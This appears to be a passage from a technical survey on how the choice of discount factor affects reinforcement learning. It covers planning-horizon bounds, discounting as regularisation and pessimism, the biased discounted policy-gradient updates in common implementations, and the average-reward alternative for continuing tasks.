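Jiang and colleagues also prove that Π never falls as γ rises. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so only one policy can be optimal unless there are ties. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal when γ is close enough to 1. No policy drops out as γ rises, because slowing the task down can offset the increase. For example, a policy that is optimal at γ = 0.95 is also optimal at γ = 0.99 in a slower version of the task, where the agent stays where it is with probability 0.81 at each step. The values in the slower task are five times the original ones, so the ranking of policies is the same.

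The number of policies matters little in a task this small. With δ = 0.05, increasing it from 1 to 1,024 raises the estimation term by a factor of about 1.4, while increasing γ from 0 to 0.99 multiplies the term by 10,000 because it scales with the squared horizon.

The next table gives the bound for ten states and two actions, with γ_true = 0.99, R_max = 1, δ = 0.05 and Π fixed at its maximum of 1,024.

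| γ_train | Discounting term G | Total bound, n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 95 | 92 | 91 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 101 | 87 | 82 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 180 | 91 | 63 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 522 | 165 | 52 |

Each extra step of effective horizon reduces the discounting term by 1 and increases the estimation error by an amount that grows with the horizon. This increase is smaller than the reduction at short horizons but larger at long ones, so the sum of the two terms is smallest somewhere in between. In this formula the best effective horizon is proportional to √n, so the agent needs four times as much data to justify planning twice as far ahead.

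More data shrinks only the estimation error. G does not depend on n, so at γ_train = 0.95 the bound never falls below 80. The actual loss may still vanish, for example if γ_train and γ_true are both above the Blackwell threshold, because they then share an optimal policy. If their optimal policies differ, more data makes the agent more likely to pick the one that is optimal for γ_train but not for γ_true.

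The numbers in the table are far too high to use as forecasts, since a loss of 522 is impossible when no policy earns more than 100. But the bound also predicts that the best γ_train rises with the amount of data, and simulations can test that prediction.

### Tasks in which a short horizon does little harm

The discounting term G is the same for every task with the same maximum reward. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016) looked for tighter limits when the agent knows the task exactly. They identified properties that control the loss, some of which depend only on the rewards and others only on the transitions. For example, if all actions in a state lead to the same distribution over next states, the agent can't influence its future, and choosing the largest immediate reward is optimal at every γ. The same is true if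 the next states differ but all have the same value. A short horizon does harm only when actions affect which states the agent reaches and some of those states are worth more than others. On randomly generated tasks, the loss followed the general pattern that the bounds predict.

### Simulations on random tasks

To test the 2015 theory, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 tasks with ten states and two actions. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states with random probabilities. The average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1, and γ_true was 0.99. For each task, they generated 1,000 data sets of each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 runs of ten random actions). They then estimated the task from each data set, computed the best policy in the estimated task for eleven values of γ_train, and measured each policy's loss in the real task at γ_true.

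The loss was U-shaped in γ_train, as the theory predicts. Averaged over all tasks, the best γ_train rose with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps when the true one was 100. The best γ_train also rose with more data in almost every individual task. A related experiment compared each policy's value in the estimated task with its value in the real one. As γ_train rose, the policies' value kept rising in the estimated task but rose and then fell in the real one. This is overfitting, in which a method fits chance features of its sample at the expense of performance elsewhere.

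Even the largest data sets contained only 500 transitions, an average of 25 per state-action pair. The random tasks also suit short horizons, because each action can lead at random to any of half the states and so has little influence after a few steps. In the distracting chain, by contrast, the agent must take 500 deliberate steps to reach the large reward. The average best γ_train of 0.6 on random tasks therefore does not indicate a suitable value for such a chain.

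Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern with UCT, a planning method that samples possible futures from the current state. On RockSample, a standard test problem in which the agent can't fully observe the state, looking an intermediate number of steps ahead gave the highest reward. The best number of steps increased as the number of sampled futures rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. The agent had an accurate simulator and lacked only enough computing time to sample it thoroughly.

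Crude value estimates can also favour a low γ_train. Petrik and Scherrer trained an agent to play Tetris, estimating the value of each position from a few standard features of the board. A cleared line counts the same whenever it happens, so γ_true is 1. Training with γ_train = 1 produced about 4,000 cleared lines per game. Training with γ_train between 0.84 and 0.88, an effective horizon of six to eight pieces, produced a bit more than 20,000.

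One possible explanation is a standard error bound that grows with the cube of the effective horizon for errors of the size Petrik and Scherrer assume. They reject it as the full explanation because they can prove that the actual error grows no faster than the horizon. They suggest that rare rewards also matter, because discounting removes value only where there are rewards, while approximation errors can arise at every step. In Tetris, a row has ten squares and a piece has four, so a player needs 2.5 pieces per line on average. This explanation is plausible, but their bound for Tetris predicts an improvement only if the approximation error is large, and they describe the bounds as quite loose in general. The fivefold improvement is much stronger evidence than the explanation.

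### Discounting as regularisation

Regularisation is any change that stops a learning method from fitting its sample too closely. *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) shows what kind of regularisation a lower discount factor provides when an agent plans in an estimated task that never ends.

Suppose the agent plans at γ_true but distrusts its estimated transitions. With probability 1 − ε it expects the next state to follow the estimate. With probability ε it expects a jump to a state drawn from a fixed distribution, the same one for every state and action. An action is then worth

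r(s, a) + γ_true(1 − ε)E[v(s′)] + γ_true · ε · (average value after a jump)

The last term is the same for every state and action, so it acts like a constant added to every reward, which can't change the best policy in a task that never ends. The rest of the formula is ordinary planning with a discount factor of (1 − ε)γ_true. Planning at 0.95 when the true factor is 0.99 therefore gives the same policy as planning at 0.99 with about a 4% chance of a random jump at every step. The distribution of jumps doesn't affect the policy, as long as it is the same for every state and action.

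The equivalence clarifies why a lower γ_train reduces overfitting. The agent plans as though actions had more similar consequences than the data suggest, so chance differences in the data influence its choice less.

Q-learning and similar methods update values directly without estimating the transitions. For these, Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, prove a matching result and relate it to earlier work. Amit, Meir and Ciosek had shown in 2020 that, in temporal-difference learning, which updates each value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, a lower discount factor is equivalent to adding a penalty on large value estimates. The algebra of a single update makes the connection visible:

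r + γ_train · v(s′) = (r + γ_true · v(s′)) − (γ_true − γ_train) · v(s′)

Using a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 lowers each update's target by 4% of the next state's estimated value. A state whose value is greatly overestimated by chance therefore passes on less of its error. This penalty is weaker in rarely visited states, although their estimates usually need the most correction.

### Offline learning and pessimism

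In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try anything new. If the data include few examples of an action, the agent may overestimate its value and never discover the mistake. Most offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic in some way, assuming the worst where data are missing.

*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a lower discount factor is itself a form of pessimism. It considers all models in which the agent follows the estimated transitions with probability 1 − ε and otherwise jumps according to some fixed distribution. The policy that does best in the worst of these models is the optimal policy for the discount factor (1 − ε)γ_true.

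This also follows from the equivalence that Rathnam and colleagues prove. One policy is optimal for every distribution of jumps, so it is optimal for the worst one. It is also optimal for the most favourable one, in which every jump lands in the best state, so one could equally call a lower discount factor a form of optimism. More importantly, ε is the same everywhere, so the agent is no more cautious about an action it has seen once than about one it has seen a thousand times. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this pessimism is coarse and say that is why it falls short of the best specialised methods.

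Their bound for algorithms that already include pessimism again adds G to an estimation error. This error shrinks with more data and is larger when the data cover the optimal policy's behaviour poorly. They also prove a guarantee for algorithms whose only safeguard is a lower γ. This guarantee holds only when the data set is large enough, and the γ_train it prescribes approaches γ_true as data accumulate.

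Hu and colleagues tested these ideas on random tasks with 900 states, ten actions and γ_true = 0.95, with half of the state-action pairs missing from the data. A lower γ_train reduced the largest error in the estimated values, and the best γ_train fell as the algorithm allowed more actions that the data did not support. However, the experiment measured the accuracy of the values, not the return of the resulting policy. A lower γ_train shrinks all values, which can cancel an overestimate without improving the choice of actions.

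The experiments on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data for offline learning, do measure the return. Hu and colleagues took 50 runs of moderate quality for each of three simulated robots and added 0 to 100 fragments of random behaviour. They compared γ = 0.99 with a lower value, usually 0.95 but sometimes 0.9, in three algorithms. BCQ restricts the agent to actions like those in the data, TD3+BC rewards it for imitating them, and COMBO adds experience generated by a learned model to the training data. The table gives scores averaged over three training runs, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100.

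| Robot and number of random fragments | BCQ, 0.99 | BCQ, lower γ | TD3+BC, 0.99 | TD3+BC, lower γ | COMBO, 0.99 | COMBO, lower γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, 0 | 59.6 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 52.2 | 26.1 | 65.5 |
| Walker2d, 100 | 18.6 | 52.1 | 2.1 | 46.6 | 13.3 | 70.7 |
| Hopper, 0 | 52.8 | 40.3 | 52.5 | 51.0 | 1.5 | 53.5 |
| Hopper, 100 | 1.0 | 41.6 | 1.5 | 46.3 | 1.3 | 52.3 |
| HalfCheetah, 0 | 40.2 | 42.1 | 45.3 | 46.9 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
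| HalfCheetah, 100 | 35.4 | 36.4 | 47.3 | 46.1 | 30.0 | 29.3 |

On Walker2d and Hopper, the lower discount factor reduced the scores of BCQ and TD3+BC by up to 12 points when the data were clean, but prevented a collapse when the data were noisy. COMBO needed the lower value even with clean data, possibly because its learned model produces noisy data of its own. On HalfCheetah, the choice of discount factor made little difference, and COMBO did slightly worse with the lower value.

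When Hu and colleagues varied the number of useful runs from 0 to 1,000 for TD3+BC, the best γ rose with the size of the data set, as the theory predicts. The best γ was also higher when TD3+BC put more weight on imitation. Lowering γ and imitating the data are both forms of regularisation, and each can partly replace the other, so a discount factor that suits one algorithm may be too low for one that regularises more strongly in other ways.

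They then tried a lower discount factor in SAC-N, an ordinary algorithm with several value networks and no other offline safeguard. The score rose from 3.6 to 97.1 on a robot-hand task with a pen, and from 2.2 to 106.4 on one with a door. On a task of moving an object, both settings scored about 0.5. Using several value networks is a common way to add caution, so these results don't fully isolate the effect of discounting. Still, 0.99 was clearly a poor setting for this algorithm on two of the four hand tasks.

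### When lowering the discount factor backfires

In offline imitation learning, the agent learns from a few recordings of an expert and a larger set of mixed quality. *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (Ahn, Shim and Lee, 2024) derives a bound with the same trade-off between discounting and estimation error, plus a term for imperfect imitation. The bound suggests that a γ_train below the true value could help.

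In practice, lowering γ from 0.99 only made two existing algorithms, DemoDICE and SMODICE, perform worse. Ahn and colleagues tested them on Hopper with one expert demonstration and a mixed set of 400 expert and 800 random runs. They traced the problem to a mismatch within the algorithms, which are designed to match how often the expert visits each state, with later visits discounted, but learn what expert behaviour looks like from recordings in which every visit counts equally. At γ = 0.95, for example, a state at step 50 should have only 0.08 times the weight of the first. The mismatch hardly matters when γ is close to 1 and the recordings are long, but it grows as γ falls.

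Ahn and colleagues correct the mismatch with inverse geometric initial state sampling. They report that the corrected algorithm, with a tuned discount factor, outperforms earlier methods with explicit regularisation. The bound doesn't account for such a mismatch, so it can't guarantee that a lower γ_train will help an existing program.

### Unevenly distributed data

Rathnam and colleagues identify a weakness in the regularisation itself. They express it as a Bayesian prior, an assumption about the transitions that the agent combines with its data. One can think of this prior as a number of imaginary observations added to the real ones. For an action that the agent has tried c times in a given state, a lower discount factor corresponds to

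c · (γ_true − γ_train)/γ_train

imaginary observations. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, that is 0.4 for an action with 10 real observations and 42 for one with 1,000. In both cases the imaginary observations make up 4% of the total. An ordinary prior adds the same number to each. Ten imaginary observations, for instance, would make up half of the total for the first action and 1% for the second, so the agent would trust its data more where it had more of them.

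A single percentage can suit all actions if they have about the same amount of data, but not if the data is uneven. A γ_train low enough to protect the agent from chance results in rarely tried actions also distorts what it has learned about frequently tried ones, and raising γ_train enough to avoid that distortion leaves little protection for the rarely tried actions. The prior also assumes the same next-state distribution for every state and action, which is a poor assumption when actions have very different effects.

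Rathnam and colleagues test two replacements that keep the true discount factor and regularise the transitions directly. The simpler one adds the same number of imaginary observations to every state-action pair, spread evenly over all next states. In their experiments it outperformed a lower discount factor across several environments. The other gives each pair its own weight,

ε = K/(K + c)

where K is large if the outcome of the action is nearly random and zero if it is certain. The formula minimises the expected squared error of the estimated transitions. For an action that leads to either of two states with equal probability, in a task with ten states, K is 1.25. The imaginary observations then get a weight of 20% after 5 trials and about 1% after 100. On small examples and a simulator of cancer treatment, this method reduced the loss without any tuning.

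K depends on the true transition probabilities, which the agent has to estimate from the same scarce data. If it uses plain frequencies, an action tried once appears to have a certain outcome, so K is zero and the formula gives no regularisation. Rathnam and colleagues point out that more accurate transitions do not always produce a better policy. In a task where the agent swims upstream towards a large reward, overestimating the chance of progress does no harm, while a smaller underestimate can make it give up swimming upstream. Versions of the method for agents that learn values directly did worse than a single global setting. The case for replacing discount regularisation is therefore strongest when the agent builds an explicit model of a small task.

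### Choosing a discount factor without knowing the answer

The random-task simulations and the D4RL experiments show that a γ_train below γ_true can produce a better policy by the true objective when data are scarce or poor. In each case the researchers identified the best value with information that a practitioner may lack. Jiang and colleagues could compute every policy's loss in the real task because they had generated its transition probabilities. On D4RL, Hu and colleagues could run each trained policy in the simulator. A hospital that learns a treatment policy from old records can't choose a discount factor by testing candidate policies on patients. The D4RL comparison also favours the lower discount factor, because Hu and colleagues chose it separately for some tasks and algorithms but kept the higher one at 0.99.

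Jiang and colleagues tested cross-validation as a way to choose γ_train. They split the recorded transitions into three parts, computed a policy for each γ_train from two of them, and scored each policy at γ_true in a separate model of the task estimated from the third. They repeated this with each part held out in turn and picked the γ_train with the best average score. Over 10,000 random tasks, cross-validation came close to the best of three fixed settings (0.3, 0.6 and 0.99) at every amount of data, while no fixed setting was best throughout.

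Cross-validation still requires the designers to know γ_true, and its scores can be misleading. A model estimated from a small sample tends to show too little randomness, which can make a myopic policy look better than it is. The procedure worked on tasks with ten states, where even a small sample covers much of the task. On a long chain, the recordings could easily never reach a distant reward. The held-out part then wouldn't contain it either, and cross-validation couldn't reveal that γ_train is too low.

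## Proofs about what policy-gradient algorithms converge to

The bounds and simulations so far concern the policy that is optimal for γ_train, either in the real task or in one estimated from data. Policy-gradient methods, which include many of the most popular algorithms for simulated robots, may not converge to that policy. They start from a policy and repeatedly change its parameters in the direction that seems to increase the return. But the direction that common implementations compute is not the gradient of either the discounted or the undiscounted return, and in some tasks following it leads to a policy that is the worst by both measures.

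### Where the discount factor enters

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and J_γ for the expected discounted return from the start of an episode. By the policy-gradient theorem, J_γ increases fastest in the direction

∇J_γ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Q_γ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The term ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in θ that makes the action taken at time t more likely. Q_γ is that action's value, the expected discounted return from time t onwards. The update therefore makes actions more likely in proportion to their value.

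The discount factor enters this formula twice. Inside Q_γ, γᵏ multiplies a reward that arrives k steps after the action. Outside Q_γ, γᵗ multiplies the contribution of the state the agent visits at time t. Both factors are needed because the return from the start weights a reward at step t + k by γᵗ⁺ᵏ, which is γᵗ times γᵏ.

Common implementations keep the inner factor and drop the outer one. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, examined all eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a widely used library. All eight drop the outer factor, and only one of the eight papers that introduced them mentions this.

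The outer factor gives late steps little influence on the update. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.0066 at step 500, so about 152 such steps have as much influence as the first step. Che, Vasan and Mahmood (2023), in *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods*, object that this wastes data from late in an episode. And if the designers want the undiscounted total, a good action at step 500 matters as much to them as one at step 0. Dropping the outer factor then weights the states correctly, but the agent still judges its actions by discounted values.

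Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, proved that several popular algorithms thought to give unbiased estimates of the natural gradient of the discounted return are biased for this reason. An actor-critic learns a value function, the critic, alongside its policy, and a natural actor-critic measures the size of each step by how much the policy changes rather than by how much θ changes. Thomas also derived unbiased versions and argued that the biased originals suit the average-reward objective better. According to Nota and Thomas, that argument covers tasks without episodes and needs an extra condition. For tasks with episodes, the common update could still have been the exact gradient of some other objective that nobody had written down.

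### An update without an objective

Nota and Thomas rule this out with a task of at most two steps. At the first step, the agent continues with probability p and otherwise ends the episode with no reward. If it continues, it earns a reward of 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its expected total reward is pq. Each probability has its own parameter.

The common update treats γq as the slope in the direction of p, because the reward comes one step after the first choice. It treats p as the slope in the direction of q, because the second choice brings the reward immediately and the outer factor that would have shrunk it is missing. If these were the slopes of a real surface, a walk around a closed loop would end at the height where it started. Take γ = 0.9 and start from p = q = 0.1:

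- raising p to 0.9 adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072
- raising q to 0.9 adds 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- lowering p back to 0.1 subtracts 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648
- lowering q back to 0.1 subtracts 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

The four changes along the walk add up to 0.064 rather than zero, so no such surface exists. If the outer factor were kept, the slope in the direction of q would be 0.9p, the changes would cancel, and the surface would be the discounted return, 0.9pq. The published proof uses an equivalent test on second derivatives, which fails for every γ below 1.

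An update can work well without being a gradient. In this task both slopes are always positive, so the agent learns to continue and collect the reward, which is optimal at every γ above 0. Nota and Thomas mention that ordinary temporal-difference learning doesn't follow a gradient either but still has convergence guarantees in some settings. They needed a different task to show that the common update can do harm.

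### Convergence to the worst policy

In that task, the agent chooses between actions A and B twice per episode. The final reward depends on the second choice. The policy has a single parameter, so the agent takes A with the same probability p both times.

| Policy | First choice | Second choice | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | +1 | −2 | +100 | 99 |
| Always B | −1 | +2 | −100 | −99 |

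Always choosing A gives a higher total reward and a higher first reward, which is the only reward that counts at γ = 0. The example uses γ = 0 to keep the arithmetic short.

Each choice changes the parameter by p(1 − p) times the difference in value between A and B. At γ = 0, that difference is 1 − (−1) = 2 for the first choice and −2 − 2 = −4 for the second. The common update adds the two changes, which gives −2p(1 − p). This is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so p falls towards 0 from any starting value in that range. The discounted return, 2p − 1, falls towards −1 and the total, 198p − 99, falls towards −99, which are the lowest values any policy can reach. With the outer factor, the second choice would have had a weight of zero at γ = 0, and the agent would have learned to choose A.

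In this task, any γ above 0.01 solves the problem, because the agent then gives enough weight to the final reward. Nota and Thomas state that similar examples exist for γ = 0.99 and higher. We can build one by putting the second choice 100 steps after the first and the final reward 500 steps after that, with nothing in between. At γ = 0.99, a standard setting, the final 100 is worth only 0.66 at the time of the second choice, so A is worth −1.34 and B is worth 1.34. The second choice now contributes −2.69 and the first still contributes 2, so the sum is negative and p again falls towards 0. Measured from the start of the episode, always choosing A has a discounted return of 0.51 and a total of 99, while always choosing B has −0.51 and −99. The agent therefore converges to the worst policy it can represent by both measures.

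The failure depends on the shared parameter, which forces the policy to use the same action probability in two states that require opposite choices. Nota and Thomas argue that such sharing is normal when the agent can't fully observe the state or uses function approximation. They are right, but a large neural network can usually tell apart states that look different, and the example can't show how often conflicts this severe occur in practice. In a revision of October 2026, they limit the result to updates computed from the current policy's own episodes with exact action values. The result does not automatically apply to algorithms that reuse old data, add a bonus for random behaviour or take natural-gradient steps.

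### A separate parameter for every action in every state

A tabular policy has separate parameters for each state, so states can't conflict in this way. A state's weight affects how fast the agent learns there but not which action it comes to prefer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that tabular policies converge to the best discounted return even though the update lacks the outer factor. The proof holds for any constant step size. It assumes that updates are exact and that the agent can start in any state. It also assumes that every policy eventually reaches the end in episodic tasks and keeps visiting every state in continuing ones.

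They also compare the speed of convergence, assuming that each state has only one best action and that the policy uses the softmax function, a standard way of turning parameters into probabilities. In the long run, the error of the common update divided by that of the correct one, at the same step size and with both updates scaled to average over states, approaches

the average over all states of (discounted share of visits)/(undiscounted share of visits)

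where both shares are those of the optimal policy. Suppose there are two states, with discounted shares of 90% and 10% and undiscounted shares of 80% and 20%. The ratio is (1.125 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.81, so dropping the outer factor reduces the error by 19%. If the discounted shares are equal but the undiscounted ones are 90% and 10%, the ratio is about 2.8 and dropping the factor slows learning down.

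However, the algorithm converges to the policy that is optimal for γ_train, which may be myopic. In the stretched example with γ = 0.99, an agent with separate parameters learns A at the first choice and B at the second. This policy maximizes the discounted return, but its undiscounted total is 1 + 2 − 100 = −97. Removing the conflict between states raises the total by 2, from −99 to −97, and the remaining shortfall of 196 is due to the discount factor.

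For policies that share parameters, Wang and colleagues prove only that the common update differs from the correct one by at most a constant times 1 − γ when both average over states in this way. If the objective is also smooth enough, the gradient of the discounted return repeatedly becomes small, though not necessarily zero. They tested neural networks on two small grid tasks and Acrobot, in which the agent swings a two-part pendulum upwards. The two updates generally behaved more alike as γ approached 1, while at lower values each sometimes learned faster than the other.

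### Reading the update as a biased gradient of the total

Designers who want the undiscounted total have little reason to care whether the update follows the discounted return. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, therefore measures its error against the gradient of the total. The analysis begins with an identity. Rearranging the equation for a state's discounted value shows that each reward equals v(sₜ) − γv(sₜ₊₁) on average. Adding up these differences over an episode gives

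expected total = E[ v(s₀) + (1 − γ) · (v(s₁) + v(s₂) + …) ]

For example, if an episode gives a reward of 1 at each of three steps and γ = 0.9, the discounted values at those steps are 2.71, 1.9 and 1. The undiscounted return is 2.71 + 0.1 × (1.9 + 1) = 3.

A change in the policy affects the right-hand side by changing the values of the states and which states the agent visits. The common update includes all of the first effect but omits the second. The omitted part has a factor of 1 − γ, so the bias is at most a constant times 1 − γ.

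The counterexample confirms this. In its original form, where the final reward comes right after the second choice, the common update is (200γ − 2)p(1 − p) and the gradient of the total is 198p(1 − p). The bias is the difference, 200(1 − γ)p(1 − p), which is proportional to 1 − γ. In the stretched version the bias is 200(1 − γ⁵⁰⁰)p(1 − p). Its bound is also proportional to 1 − γ, but the constant is 500 times as large, and at γ = 0.99 the bias is larger than the gradient itself. The update points the right way only when γ exceeds 0.01^(1/500), or about 0.9908, the same value at which the agent on the 500-step chain stopped preferring the small reward. So a bias with a bound proportional to 1 − γ can still be large at γ = 0.99 if the task has long delays. The constant in Nota's general bound grows with the number of states, the largest possible total and the policy's influence on where the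 agent goes, and Nota calls one step in the derivation crude.

Nota then lets γ rise during training. As usual, the step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The difference 1 − γ must also shrink at least in proportion to the step size. With a step size of 1/i at update i, for example, γ could be 0.99 at update 100 and 0.9999 at update 10,000. Under these conditions, the gradient of the undiscounted total converges to zero.

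Nota describes this as a slow increase in γ, but the condition only sets a minimum speed, so setting γ = 1 from the first update also satisfies it. The theorem does not justify discounting early in training. Any reason to do so has to come from noise, which the theorem excludes by assuming exact updates. Nota also describes the end point as locally optimal, but a zero gradient alone does not guarantee that. In the counterexample, the gradient of the total also approaches zero as p approaches 0, where the policy is at its worst.

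### Guarantees with sampled episodes

In *Theoretical Guarantees of Fictitious Discount Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2021) do allow for noise. Their true objective is the average reward per step over an episode of H steps, and the discount factor is artificial. They trace the practice of using only the inner discount factor to average-reward research, including Baxter and Bartlett (2001). They also cite earlier studies of how average and discounted reward relate, including Kakade's *Optimizing Average Reward Using Discounted Rewards* (2001).

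The analysis shows a trade-off between bias and noise. One part of the bound on the bias, measured against the gradient of the average reward, is proportional to 1 − γ. The maximum size of a sampled update is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − γ), and the bound on the noise is proportional to the square of that size divided by the number of episodes per update. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore cuts that part of the bias bound to a tenth, but keeping the noise bound the same takes about 100 times as many episodes per update.

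Guo and colleagues compare an algorithm that uses only the inner factor with one that uses both. They set γ = 1 − 1/H^σ for some σ between 0 and 1, so that the effective horizon grows with the episode length H. With enough updates, the best policy found during training comes close to the best attainable average, but a bias remains. The leading term of this bias shrinks like 1/H^(σ/2) with the inner factor alone and like 1/H^σ with both. For H = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, σ is 2/3 and these rates are 0.1 and 0.01, which seems to favour restoring the outer factor.

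But at this length, the constants make both bounds too large to be informative. No policy can lose more than 1 per step, yet with ten states and two actions, the leading term for the inner factor alone is at least 200 × 0.1 = 20, even before other constants. The bound for both factors contains another term that shrinks quickly toward zero as H grows but exceeds 800,000 at H = 1,000. Comparing the bounds becomes meaningful only for much longer episodes, and even then a smaller upper bound would not prove that the algorithm does better.

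The guarantees also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy that picks one fixed action per state. The distracting chain violates this assumption, because an agent that stays with the small reward never visits the rest of the chain. When the assumption holds, the effect of an action on later states fades at a steady rate, and a long enough effective horizon captures most of it. So the guarantees don't cover some of the tasks in which discounting does the most damage.

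The results rest on quite different assumptions about the policy and the gradients:

| Result | Objective | Policy | Gradients | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nota and Thomas | discounted and total | one shared parameter | exact | can converge to the worst policy |
| Wang and colleagues, first result | discounted | tabular | exact | converges to the best discounted return |
| Wang and colleagues, second result | discounted | shared parameters, smooth objective | exact | gradient repeatedly becomes small |
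| Nota | total | shared parameters, smooth | exact | gradient vanishes as γ rises to 1 |
| Guo and colleagues | average over an episode | tabular | sampled | near the best, apart from a bias |

None of the positive results covers a typical neural network trained on sampled data. Nota's theorem allows shared parameters but requires a smoothness condition that, according to Nota, standard networks rarely meet.

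### Putting the missing weight back

The simplest correction multiplies each step's contribution by γᵗ, as the theorem requires, but this brings back tiny weights late in the episode. Che and colleagues propose weighting each state by the average of γᵗ over all the agent's visits to it. If the agent visits a state at steps 0 and 500 and γ = 0.99, the simple correction weights the visits 1 and 0.0066, while averaging weights both about 0.50. The state's total weight is the same, but the agent learns equally from both visits, which reduces the noise.

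In large tasks, the agent rarely visits the same state twice. Che and colleagues therefore train an extra neural network to predict γᵗ from the state. Because the network is trained to minimise the squared error, its best prediction is the average of γᵗ for that state. They prove that the exact averages, suitably scaled, restore the gradient of the discounted return, but the network only approximates these averages.

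Their first test has two states that alternate forever. One action gives a reward of +1 in the first state and −1 in the second, and the other action does the reverse. The policy again has a single parameter. The contributions of the two states cancel, so the common update is always zero and the agent learns nothing. At γ = 0.9, both corrections led to the optimal policy, and averaging got there faster. The common update's failure matters only to someone who wants to maximize the discounted return, because every policy has a long-run average reward of zero and the first reward is the only reason to prefer one action to the other.

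In the remaining tests on control tasks, Che and colleagues trained agents with a discount but scored them on total reward, which makes these tests more relevant to the undiscounted objective. They added each correction to PPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm, and trained it ten times on each of four simulated robots. The simple correction lowered the final scores. Zhang and colleagues also found that it made PPO worse on some tasks. Averaging matched uncorrected PPO. On a real robotic arm, both corrections did slightly better than no correction.

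Averaging had a clear advantage on two other tasks, Point Mass and a version of Mountain Car with continuous actions. Che and colleagues suspected that dropping the outer factor causes a larger bias in these tasks. They couldn't compute the bias directly, so they measured how much the states in the training data differed from the starting states, because the bias can be large only if the two differ a lot. The distance was 0.56 for Mountain Car, 0.27 for Point Mass, and less than 0.10 for three of the four robots. The fourth, Swimmer, had a distance of 0.28, but averaging did not help it within two million steps.

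The theory doesn't predict an improvement in the total on any of these tasks. Averaging brings the update closer to the gradient of the discounted return, so the gains in the total on Point Mass and Mountain Car show only that the two objectives agreed well enough on those tasks. In the stretched example, a perfectly corrected agent with one shared parameter would learn to choose A and earn 99. With separate parameters for the two choices, the same correction would leave its total at −97.

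## Continuing tasks and the average-reward alternative

The policy-gradient proofs use the discounted return from the start of an episode, but a continuing task has no episodes. An agent that routes internet packets, manages a warehouse's stock or controls the temperature of a data centre runs indefinitely, and its designers usually want a high average reward per step. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue that discounting suits such tasks badly for a more basic reason than short-sightedness, which is that the usual definition of an optimal policy no longer identifies one when the agent uses function approximation.

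Whether a task is continuing can be a design choice. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) trained a simulated humanoid to run under two versions of a task. The first version counted only the rewards up to a fall. In the second, the robot was set upright after each fall, with a penalty of 10, and carried on. With SAC, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, the agent trained on the second version earned 8.0 per step and fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps. The agent trained on the first version earned 6.2 per step under the same scoring and fell about once.

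### Policies that discounted values cannot rank

When the agent can choose its action separately in each of finitely many states, there is always an optimal policy, meaning one that no other policy beats in any state. With function approximation, an optimal policy may not exist.

Suppose the agent alternates between states X and Y whatever it does. Action A pays 3 in X and nothing in Y, while action B pays nothing in X and 4 in Y. The best policy takes A in X and B in Y. But if the two states look the same to the agent, it has to act the same way in both. At γ = 0.5 its options are:

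| Policy | Value from X | Value from Y | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.5 |
| Always B | 2.67 | 5.33 | 2 |

Each policy is better in one state and worse in the other, so neither is optimal by the definition. No random policy is optimal either, because raising the probability of A always raises the value from X and lowers the value from Y.

In this task the conflict disappears once γ exceeds 0.75, because a reward of 4 one step later is then worth more than 3 now. More generally, if the long-run average doesn't depend on the starting state, a γ close enough to 1 ranks the policy with the higher average above the other, though how close it must be depends on the two policies.

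### Weighting the states

To rank all policies, the designers need a single number for each. An obvious choice is the discounted value averaged over a fixed distribution of starting states. This objective is well defined, and the policy-gradient theorem uses it. The title of the 2019 paper is therefore too strong if read as a claim about every form of discounting.

Naik and colleagues reject this objective for continuing tasks because it gives too much weight to the agent's starting states, which it may never see again. Suppose the example had a third state, Z, where the agent starts before moving to X and never returning. In Z, action A gives a reward of 10 and B gives 0. At γ = 0.9, always choosing A is worth 24.2 from Z and always choosing B is worth 17.1, so A scores higher on the discounted objective. But B has the higher value in both X and Y, where the agent spends the rest of its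 life, and an agent that always chooses B has made up the missed 10 after 20 steps there. B scores higher on the discounted objective only when γ exceeds about 0.96.

Someone whose true discount factor is 0.9 should choose A. The objection applies only if γ is artificial and the designers care about the long run.

Alternatively, one can weight each state by how often the policy itself visits it in the long run. Call this distribution d, and the policy's average reward g. If the current state is drawn from d, then so is the next one, and the one after that. The expected reward is therefore g at every step, and

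average of v(s) over d = g + γg + γ²g + … = g/(1 − γ)

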